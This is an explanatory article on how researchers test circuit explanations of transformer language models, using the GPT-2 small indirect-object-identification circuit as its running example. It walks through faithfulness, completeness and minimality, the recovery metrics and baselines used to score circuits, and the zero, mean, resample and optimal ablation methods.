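# Judging circuit explanations of neural networks: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

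## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think is responsible for one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to turn the computations inside a trained network into steps a person can follow. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections between its components, but if a few dozen components produce the behaviour, a researcher can study those and ignore the rest. A proposed circuit can look plausible and still leave out half of the components the network uses. To test it, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, run the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

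### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, the only components that carry information from one token position to another. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that most circuit papers study, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each and 12 MLP layers.

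Each of these components adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any layer, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it and "writes" by adding a vector to it. So the input to a head in layer 9 is a sum that includes the output of each head in layer 2. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs also add up, so each head can count as a separate component.

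This additive structure lets researchers draw the network as a graph. A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection by which one component reads another's output. Since the stream holds every earlier output, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small has 156 components and, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), 32,491 edges. The number is this large partly because each head has three inputs, which are counted separately. The query and key together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Of the edges, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output. A circuit, C, is a subset of these nodes or edges. The full model, M, is the network with nothing removed, and the complement is everything in M that is not in C.

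The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network into nodes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list options that people have used: whole heads and MLPs; separate queries, keys and values; single neurons; and a separate node for each token position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) goes further and treats individual entries of the activations (the numbers a component computes on a given input) as nodes. A circuit of 26 heads therefore covers much more of a network than a circuit of 26 neurons, so node counts from different papers can't be compared on their own.

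### Putting a number on the behaviour

After its last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A normalising step then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. The normalising constant cancels in the subtraction, so the logit difference also equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, which is how Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) write it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. At a logit difference of 0, the two tokens are equally probable. At 3.56, a value that will come up often, the correct token is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

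*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends the logit difference over the probability of the correct answer because it filters out components that help both candidates equally. For example, a head that promotes names in general makes "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Probability can also fail to register components that push the correct answer down. However, the logit difference ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a circuit that ranks "Mary" well above "John" could score well even if it gives most of its probability to an irrelevant word.

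Some tasks have many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any ending from 42 to 99 is correct. Researchers therefore add up the probabilities of those endings and subtract the total probability of the endings 00 to 41. Other researchers compare the entire output of the circuit with that of the full model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

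### Why a circuit cannot run by itself

Suppose a researcher wants to run a circuit without some head in layer 2. Every later component still reads a sum that used to include the head's output, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace it. Leaving the term out is the same as setting it to zero, which is also a choice of value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Removing that offset can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

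Ablation, or knockout, means replacing a component's output with another value so that it no longer carries information about the input. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another prompt, often a "corrupted" copy of the original with one crucial feature changed. Hanna and colleagues, for example, change "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, to "The key on the cabinet". The choice of replacement can change a circuit's score considerably.

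Researchers can ablate a node, in which case every component downstream receives the replacement, or a single edge, in which case only one reader does. The edge version works as follows in Hanna and colleagues' account. They first run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output z′ of every node. Then they run it on the clean prompt, but feed each node v the following input:

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

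The sum is over all nodes upstream of v. For each node, z is its output in the current run, and i is 1 if its edge to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. This is the full model on the clean prompt when every i is 1, and the full model on the corrupted prompt when every i is 0. When some are 1 and others are 0, z may differ from the node's normal output because the node may itself have received partly corrupted input.

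"The circuit's output" is therefore always the output of the whole network, in which the circuit processes the real prompt and the remaining components supply replacement values from elsewhere. So a score depends on both the circuit and the choice of those values.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues published the circuit that most later work uses as a benchmark. Conmy, Hanna, Bhaskar and their respective colleagues all test their methods on its task. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which is tiny and old by present standards, but few circuits have been checked for flaws by so many people.

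The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the average logit difference is 3.56. The correct name's average probability is only 49%, so much of the probability goes to other words.

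A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads do essentially this. They counted each head at each token position as a separate node, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes.

They found most of it by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. It takes a head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names and inserts it only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen receiver. If the logit difference drops a lot, the route matters. They found the heads that write the answer by using the final output as the receiver. They then used the queries of those heads as the receiver to find the heads that steer their attention, and continued in this way back towards the input. The table lists the 26 heads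 by class (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero).

| Class | Heads | Token position where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", the word after the first "John" |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" |
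| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" |

The computation starts by detecting the repeated name. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. The Induction Heads produce the same signal using information from the Previous Token Heads, which copy to "went" the fact that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the Induction Heads match this information to the current word and attend to "went", which also indicates the position of the first "John".

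At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject, here "John") attend to the second "John" and read the signal there. Their output enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and makes those heads attend less to "John". This output carries both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and position has more than twice the effect of identity on the logit difference. The Name Mover Heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to, so with less attention on "John" they mostly copy "Mary".

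The remaining two classes of heads do not fit the three-step story. The Negative Name Mover Heads attend to the same names as the Name Mover Heads but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this might be a form of hedging that limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. The Backup Name Mover Heads normally contribute little and take over the copying only when the regular Name Mover Heads are ablated.

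The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is strong for the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through the weights that determine what a head writes. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the Duplicate Token Heads less thoroughly, and list checks on them that they skipped for lack of time. They also label three heads in the circuit (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are hard to read.

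Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers when they ran the circuit, even though knocking out all MLPs after the first makes the model unable to do the task. Strictly speaking, the IOI circuit is 26 heads plus twelve intact MLP layers whose role nobody had worked out at the time.

### Three ways to be wrong

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit, each aimed at a different mistake.

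A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model on the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is the most common test and takes the least compute, since a single set of runs yields a score.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the full model uses. Imagine a model that contains two copies of the same machinery and needs only one of them to get the answer. A researcher who finds one copy will measure perfect faithfulness and never learn about the other. Completeness is meant to catch this error. It requires that circuit and full model stay alike when researchers remove the same components from both. Take the known copy away from both, and the circuit collapses while the full model carries on, which exposes the omission. (Some papers use "completeness" for something else: they ablate the circuit itself inside the full model and measure how much of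 the behaviour disappears. "Removal test" is a less confusing name for that.)

A circuit can be faithful and complete but still include unnecessary components. The full model, for example, meets both requirements perfectly but explains nothing. Minimality rules it out by requiring every part of the circuit to affect the behaviour in at least one setting. One setting is enough because some components, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads, have a clear effect only once other heads are removed. Removing one of them from an otherwise intact circuit may change almost nothing.

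All three criteria concern which components belong in the circuit, not what each component does. A circuit could satisfy all three even if the labels in the table above were attached to the wrong heads, so the labels need separate evidence of the kind Wang and colleagues gathered for the Name Mover Heads.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is laborious, so several algorithms automate the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works back from the output to the input, replacing one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. This requires a separate run of the model for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP),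 which estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation, and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. The estimate is inaccurate where the score does not respond linearly, and an edge with zero gradient looks unimportant even if replacing it would change the score. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, five in their experiments. Other methods learn a mask over the edges. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge a mask value between 0 (corrupted activation) and 1 (clean activation). It adjusts all the mask values together by gradient descent, keeping the output close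 to the full model's while pushing most of them to 0, and then rounds each to 0 or 1.

Researchers still use these methods regularly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents ACDC step by step, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG for its circuit experiments, and *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) adapts Edge Pruning to a model that predicts time series.

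These search methods often optimise something close to the score by which people then judge the circuit. ACDC and Edge Pruning look for a circuit that has few edges and is faithful, meaning that its output stays close to the full model's. Neither looks for other parts of the model that could do the same job. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* chooses masks that minimise the task error plus the number of nodes kept, so its search rewards a circuit for getting the right answer even when the full model would not. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate examples for finding a circuit and for testing it, and they report that the usual practice before then was to use the same examples for both.

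## Scoring how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

Wang and colleagues report that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. To calculate such a figure, researchers must choose a measure of the behaviour and a rule for converting that measure into a percentage. These choices can make the same circuit look much better or worse, even if the ablation stays the same.

### What each measure leaves out

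Logit difference, probability and accuracy can change by very different amounts in the same experiment. Wang and colleagues provide a good example, although they collected the numbers for another purpose. They tried to fool the model by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. Both names now occur twice, so crossing out the repeated name no longer leaves an answer. As a control, they also tried an extra sentence about John. These are the results for the full model, with nothing removed:

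| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Correct name ranked above the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 99.3% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 99.6% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 76.6% |

(The 3.55 differs slightly from the 3.56 they give elsewhere.) If a circuit, run on the standard prompts, produced the numbers in the bottom row, it would have recovered 35% of the logit difference, 73% of the probability and 77% of the accuracy. The measures also disagree in the control row, where the sentence about John barely changes the logit difference but raises the probability of "Mary" by a fifth, presumably by lowering the probability of words that aren't names.

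Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks highest. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt would be 100% accurate, even though it scores the correct name only slightly above the incorrect one. Some researchers use top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the k highest-ranked tokens. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list it among several measures in the literature and treat the choice of measure as another decision left to the experimenter.

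Accuracy also compares the circuit with the correct answers, whereas faithfulness is about how well it matches the full model. If a task has two possible answers, and the model and circuit each get 90 of 100 prompts right but fail on different ones, their accuracies are identical but they give the same answer on only 80 prompts. A researcher can detect this by counting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong. The difference would matter little on the standard IOI prompts, where the model ranks the names wrongly only 0.7% of the time, but it could matter a lot on the prompts with the extra sentence about Mary, where the model is wrong almost a quarter of the time.

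KL divergence compares the entire output distributions of the model and the circuit. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and "the" 48%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2%, "the" 5% and "them" 43%. The circuit gets a perfect score on every other measure above, but the KL divergence is about 1.1, where 0 would be an exact match. The switch from "the" to "them" is irrelevant if the claim is only that the circuit explains the choice between the two names, but it is a serious error if the claim is that the circuit reproduces what the model does on these prompts. KL divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a circuit favours the correct answer too weakly or too strongly.

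### From a logit difference to 87%

Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average logit difference over the IOI prompts when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. They measure faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which is 0.46 for their circuit. Since F(M) is 3.56, F(C) is 3.10, and the recovery score is:

F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the missing 13% reduces the ratio of the correct name's probability to the wrong one's by more than a third, from about 35 to about 22.

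Dividing by F(M) assumes that a circuit with no information about the prompt would score 0. This isn't always true. A model might prefer "is" to "are" before it has read the subject of the sentence, and on prompts that call for "is" it would then score above 0 with everything ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract a baseline, F(∅), the score when every node in the network is ablated:

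recovery = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Setting the ablated nodes to their average values gives a baseline model that still has general information about the task but none about the specific prompt. A recovery of 0% means that the circuit does no better than this baseline, and 100% means that it matches the full model.

The baseline can noticeably change the score. If F(∅) were 1 for the IOI circuit, the recovery score would be 2.10 / 2.56 = 82%. If it were −1, the score would be 4.10 / 4.56 = 90%. The gap between circuit and model is 0.46 in both cases, but the range from baseline to model is wider in the second.

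For the actual IOI circuit, the baseline probably matters little. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so if every head outputs an average, the prediction at the final "to" can't depend on which names are in the prompt. The names are random, so a general bias towards "Mary" would raise the score on some prompts and lower it equally on others. F(∅) should therefore be close to 0. This argument doesn't apply to a dataset in which one answer is correct more often than the other.

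Some researchers use a different baseline, the full model's score on the corrupted prompts. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, include this version in their software library. If the corruption reverses the correct answer, the baseline is negative and can be as far below zero as the full model's score on the original prompts is above it. With a baseline of −3.56, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 would recover 94%.

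This is reasonable when the complement also gets its values from the corrupted prompt, because an empty circuit then reproduces the baseline and scores 0%. However, Seth and colleagues use the same formula when they replace the complement with zeros or averages. An empty circuit might then produce a logit difference of 0 between the two answers, which would score 50% with a baseline of −3.56. Readers can only spot such problems if a paper reports the three underlying scores as well as the percentage.

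Researchers still use the version from Marks and colleagues on larger models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to Llama 3.1 8B, also with mean ablation. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, they report near-perfect faithfulness for circuits of about 200 MLP neurons, measured on 40 held-out pairs of prompts per task. They plot the score over a range of circuit sizes, while other researchers summarize such a curve by the area under it. They also replace C in the formula with its complement to test the effect of removing the circuit, for which the ideal score is 0.

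### Averaging before or after dividing

A recovery score for a whole dataset requires both averaging and dividing, and the order matters. Write f(C, x) for the circuit's logit difference on a single prompt x, and f(M, x) for the full model's. The two options, leaving out the baseline, are:

ratio of averages = average of f(C, x) / average of f(M, x)

average of ratios = average of [ f(C, x) / f(M, x) ]

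Average recovery percentages can hide how far a circuit's scores are from the model's. Suppose the model scores 4 on an easy prompt and 0.5 on a hard one, while the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the ratio of averages is 100%. The separate ratios are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Neither percentage shows that the circuit misses the model's score by 1 on both prompts, but the average absolute gap does.

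The average of ratios gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model barely favours either answer. If the model scores 0.01 and the circuit scores 3, that prompt contributes 30,000%. Miller and colleagues found several IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Prompts that the model gets wrong produce even stranger results. If the model scores −0.5, a circuit that scores −1 is more wrong than the model but gets 200%, while a circuit that scores 3 has the correct answer but gets −600%. Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the model's score on a prompt can also be close to the baseline.

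Wang and colleagues average over the prompts first, which is more stable. Miller and colleagues found that this gives a lower percentage for the IOI circuit. But prompts on which the circuit scores too high then cancel out prompts on which it scores too low. When Miller and colleagues scored the prompts separately, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend that researchers also look at the worst cases.

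Papers aren't always consistent about which version they use. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, say they follow the definition by Marks and colleagues, who average their scores over the dataset before dividing. But the formula in Hanna and Mueller divides for each prompt and then averages. The difference will matter for one of their results below.

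### Loss recovered

When researchers want to know how well a replacement preserves the model's predictions in general, rather than on a particular task, they use the model's loss. This is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

The most common use is for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. The rewriting is imperfect. Marks and colleagues found that the errors of their SAEs accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. To see how much this matters, a researcher can feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation and measure the loss again:

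loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with replacement) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

The baseline loss typically comes from setting the same activation to zero.

Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about what a network computes, uses the same fraction. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the loss should stay almost unchanged. The baseline is usually the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. Miller and colleagues consider causal scrubbing a rigorous way to evaluate circuits, but they left its path-by-path ablations out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

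Loss recovered depends on the baseline in the same way as the recovery scores above, but the effect can be far larger. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model and 3.4 with the replacement. The replacement recovers 7.6 / 8 = 95% if the baseline loss is 11, but 1.6 / 2 = 80% if it is 5. Zeroing an important activation can raise the loss to around 11, which is roughly what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

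Almost any replacement looks good against a baseline this poor. One that does twice the damage, with a loss of 3.8, would still recover 90%, compared with 60% against a baseline loss of 5. Even the "95%" replacement disturbs the model considerably, since a 0.4 increase in loss means that the model gives the actual next token a third less probability, on (geometric) average.

The simplest remedy is to report the increase in loss itself, 0.4 here, which needs no baseline. This number is hard to judge on its own, since the same increase could be trivial for a weak model and severe for a strong one. It is easier to interpret when converted to the training compute an ordinary model would need to reach a loss of 3.4. If that is a tenth of the original compute, the replacement has lost the benefit of most of the training, whatever its percentage score. The conversion requires knowing how loss falls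 with compute for that family of models. Switching to a mean-ablation baseline takes less work. It will often give a lower baseline loss than zero ablation, and therefore a stricter score, but the score still depends on which activations the researcher averages.

### Scores above 100% and below zero

These formulas can give scores below 0 or above 100%. A circuit scores above 100% if its logit difference is larger than the full model's. Without a baseline, a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. With a baseline, it means only that the circuit does worse than the baseline. If F(∅) is 1, for example, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 gets a negative score even though it still gives the correct answer the higher logit.

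Hanna and Mueller reported some unusually extreme values. They studied how models process garden-path sentences, which invite one reading but later turn out to need another. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if he signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. For "The guitarist knew the song", the competing continuations are a full stop and "was". The circuits consist of SAE features in two models, Pythia-70m and the much larger Gemma-2-2b. Hanna and Mueller measured the behaviour as the logit difference between the two continuations, and the baseline is that difference with all features set to zero.

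| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Three of these circuits recover less than a quarter of the behaviour, and the fourth recovers 348%. Hanna and Mueller think the fourth circuit lacks many important features that lower the score. Leaving such features out can push a circuit's score above the model's. In support, they found that faithfulness slowly approached 1, with some reversals, as they lowered the threshold and let more features in. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many for them to label by hand.

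The 3.48 could also be partly due to the order of averaging, because the formula divides for each sentence separately before averaging, and the dataset has only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 sentences scored exactly 1 and the last scored about 60, the average would be 3.48. A score of 60 is quite possible when the full model's preference on a sentence is close to the baseline. So the average alone doesn't show whether the circuit overshoots on most sentences or overshoots wildly on a few.

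Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they have not captured the full mechanism, and they rely on a separate experiment for their main claims. They reversed Pythia's preferred reading by switching groups of features on and off, such as those that detect subjects and objects. Doing the same to random features had no effect. This is good evidence that those features matter, but it doesn't show that the circuit is a faithful copy of the model.

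Seth and colleagues handle extreme values more carefully. Their library reports negative scores unchanged and treats them as a sign that the behaviour has reversed. If the full model's score is nearly equal to the baseline, or below it, the library marks the result as invalid instead of printing a number. It also has an option to clip scores to between 0 and 1, which is risky because it would turn the 3.48 above into a perfect 1.

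### Early layers left intact

Hanna and Mueller also measured the garden-path faithfulness scores without ablating the features in the earliest layers, whether or not those features had qualified for the circuit. They left the embeddings and layer 0 intact in Pythia, and layers 0 to 2 in Gemma.

Hanna and Mueller took this practice from Marks and colleagues, who measured faithfulness starting at layer 2. Features in early layers mostly detect specific words. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on new sentences, and a circuit found on sentences about parents and athletes is unlikely to contain the feature for "secretaries". Without that feature, the rest of the circuit would not receive the word, and a sound mechanism for matching verbs to subjects would fail. Hanna and Mueller used the same sentences for finding and testing circuits, so their tests contained no new words. But a word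 that occurs in only one of their sentences has little effect on average, and its feature often missed the threshold.

The reasoning is sensible, but leaving the early layers intact changes what the score measures. The 0.20 for the 155-feature circuit in Pythia measures those features together with everything in the embeddings and layer 0, where each SAE has a dictionary of 32,768 features (few active on any one input). The extra information probably raises the score of a circuit that falls short of the model. Hanna and Mueller give no scores with the early layers ablated, so the size of the effect is unknown.

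Their baseline, the score with all features ablated, is also a problem. The circuit runs with intact early layers and the baseline doesn't, so the circuit's score includes whatever the early layers recover by themselves. Leaving the same layers intact in the baseline would fix this, and an empty circuit would then score exactly 0. The IOI result needs a similar qualification, because the 87% is the score of 26 heads with all twelve MLP layers left intact.

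## Choosing what replaces the removed components

The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of GPT-2 small. They replaced whole heads with their average outputs over prompts about unrelated people, and they let each circuit head run only at the token position where they claim it acts. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings that seem just as reasonable, and some of these gave the circuit a score well over 100%.

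### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six. Even Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, who both worked on the IOI task, differ on four of them:

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons, SAE features | heads | heads and MLPs |
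| Component | node, edge, path | node | edge |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, resample | mean | resample |
| Token positions | all, or those the circuit specifies | specified | all |
| Direction | destroy a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | destroy | destroy |
| Set | circuit or complement | complement | complement |

Granularity is the size of the nodes, and the component is what the researcher replaces. Node ablation is less precise than edge ablation because it affects every later component instead of just one, so it can have side effects unrelated to the task.

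A path is a complete chain from input to output, and ablating paths is more precise than ablating edges. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B feeds both C and D. Edge ablation can cut the edge from A to B, but it can't remove A's influence on C while preserving its influence on D, because both influences pass through that edge. Path ablation can do this, but large models have far too many paths for it to be practical.

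Some circuits include a head only at particular token positions. Head 0.1, for example, belongs to the IOI circuit only at the second "John", so Wang and colleagues replaced its output everywhere else. Other researchers count a head as inside or outside the circuit for the whole prompt.

### Destroying and restoring

Direction and set together determine what a good result looks like. A researcher can start with a clean prompt and destroy information by inserting other values, or start with a corrupted prompt and restore activations from the clean run. Either intervention can target the circuit or its complement, which gives four tests:

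| Prompt | Intervention | Applied to | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | destroy | circuit | the model loses the behaviour |
| Corrupted | restore | circuit | the model regains the behaviour |
| Clean | destroy | complement | the model keeps the behaviour |
| Corrupted | restore | complement | the model still fails |

Destroying the circuit is the removal test, and destroying the complement is the usual test of faithfulness. A commenter on the blog post in which Miller and colleagues presented their paper connects the four tests to necessity and sufficiency. If the model fails without the circuit, or still fails after everything else is back to normal, the circuit is necessary. If the circuit's clean activations are enough to bring the behaviour back, or the behaviour survives the loss of everything else, the circuit is sufficient. (This assumes that no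 backup component steps in.)

Ablating every component outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. With ablation, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit, whereas with restoration it can also pass through any later component outside the circuit.

Restoring also gives each circuit head the output it would have in the intact model, even if that output depends on components the circuit leaves out. For example, restoring just the three Name Mover Heads should bring back much of the preference for "Mary", because their stored outputs already contain the answer. A circuit that left out everything upstream of those heads could therefore do well on this test. It would do badly if the researcher destroyed the complement instead, because the Name Mover Heads would no longer receive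 the information about which name to avoid.

### What each value deletes

A head's output on a prompt x can be written as c + v(x), where c is its average over the reference prompts and v(x) is the deviation from that average on this particular prompt. The common replacement values treat the two parts differently:

- Zero ablation removes both c and v(x).
- Mean ablation removes v(x) and keeps c.
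- Resample ablation keeps c and replaces v(x) with v(x′), the deviation on some other prompt x′.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a head's output can include information common to every sentence of this form, such as general grammar or a signal that a name comes next. Mean and resample ablation leave that information in place, so they isolate the part of the computation that depends on which names are in the prompt. Zero ablation removes the common information too, which can give later components inputs outside their normal range. Adding random noise to the token embeddings can also cause this problem.

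In resample ablation, the replacement value v(x′) is evidence for a different answer, a problem that mean ablation mostly avoids. Miller and colleagues give an example from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component is mean-ablated, the model picks the right sport about 33% of the time, which is chance level. When every component is resample-ablated, it scores 0%, because the corrupted prompt is always about an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scores 0% when the rest of the model is resample-ablated. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit. Ablating their circuit destroyed performance with either type of replacement, which supports their claim about where the recall happens.

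Mean ablation has its own weakness, because an average can be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares it. The later component always computes 1 in the intact model and under resample ablation, but under mean ablation it receives 0 and computes 0. The commenter on the blog post generalized this by writing the resulting score as f(x, y), where x stands for the activations left in place and y for the replaced ones. Mean ablation gives f(x, average of y), while a single resampling gives f(x, y) for one y. Both approximate the average of f(x, y) over many resamplings with less computation, but they can differ greatly when f is not linear.

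A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies the dataset used to compute the mean. An average over IOI prompts with random names preserves the information that the next token should be a name. An average over general web text loses this information, and Miller and colleagues agree with a comment that it should therefore work about as well as zeros for removing it.

### The constant that does the least damage

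Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by misleading information in the new value. For example, if a Name Mover Head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about Alice, later components receive evidence for "Alice", which may also conflict with what other heads supply. A researcher who wants to know how much a component matters would want to measure deletion while keeping spoofing to a minimum.

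Their solution is to use whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x, a) is the model's output on prompt x with the component set to a, M(x) is the output of the intact model, and L measures the difference between them (KL divergence in Li and Janson's circuit experiments). The average is over the prompts of the task. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

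If a replacement carries no information about the current prompt, it can't do better than a* on average. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. By definition, a* minimizes g, so zero and mean ablation, which each fix the component at one value, can't have a lower average loss. Resampling from an unrelated prompt chooses a at random, so its expected loss is an average of g over the possible draws, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. Since a* also reveals nothing about the prompt, any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing.

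Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So about two thirds of the damage from mean-ablating a typical component comes from spoofing.

Replacing a component's value with its value on a copy of the prompt with different names worked much better than resampling at random. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as this method. The copy shares most of its tokens with the original prompt, so the replacement activation rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the copy's activation still depends on the original prompt and may carry useful information about it.

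Li and Janson then used a search algorithm to find circuits under each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the circuits found with optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those found with corrupted copies, 62% lower than those with means and 88% lower than those with random resampling. The type of ablation also affects how good the hand-made IOI circuit looks. Under the other types, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

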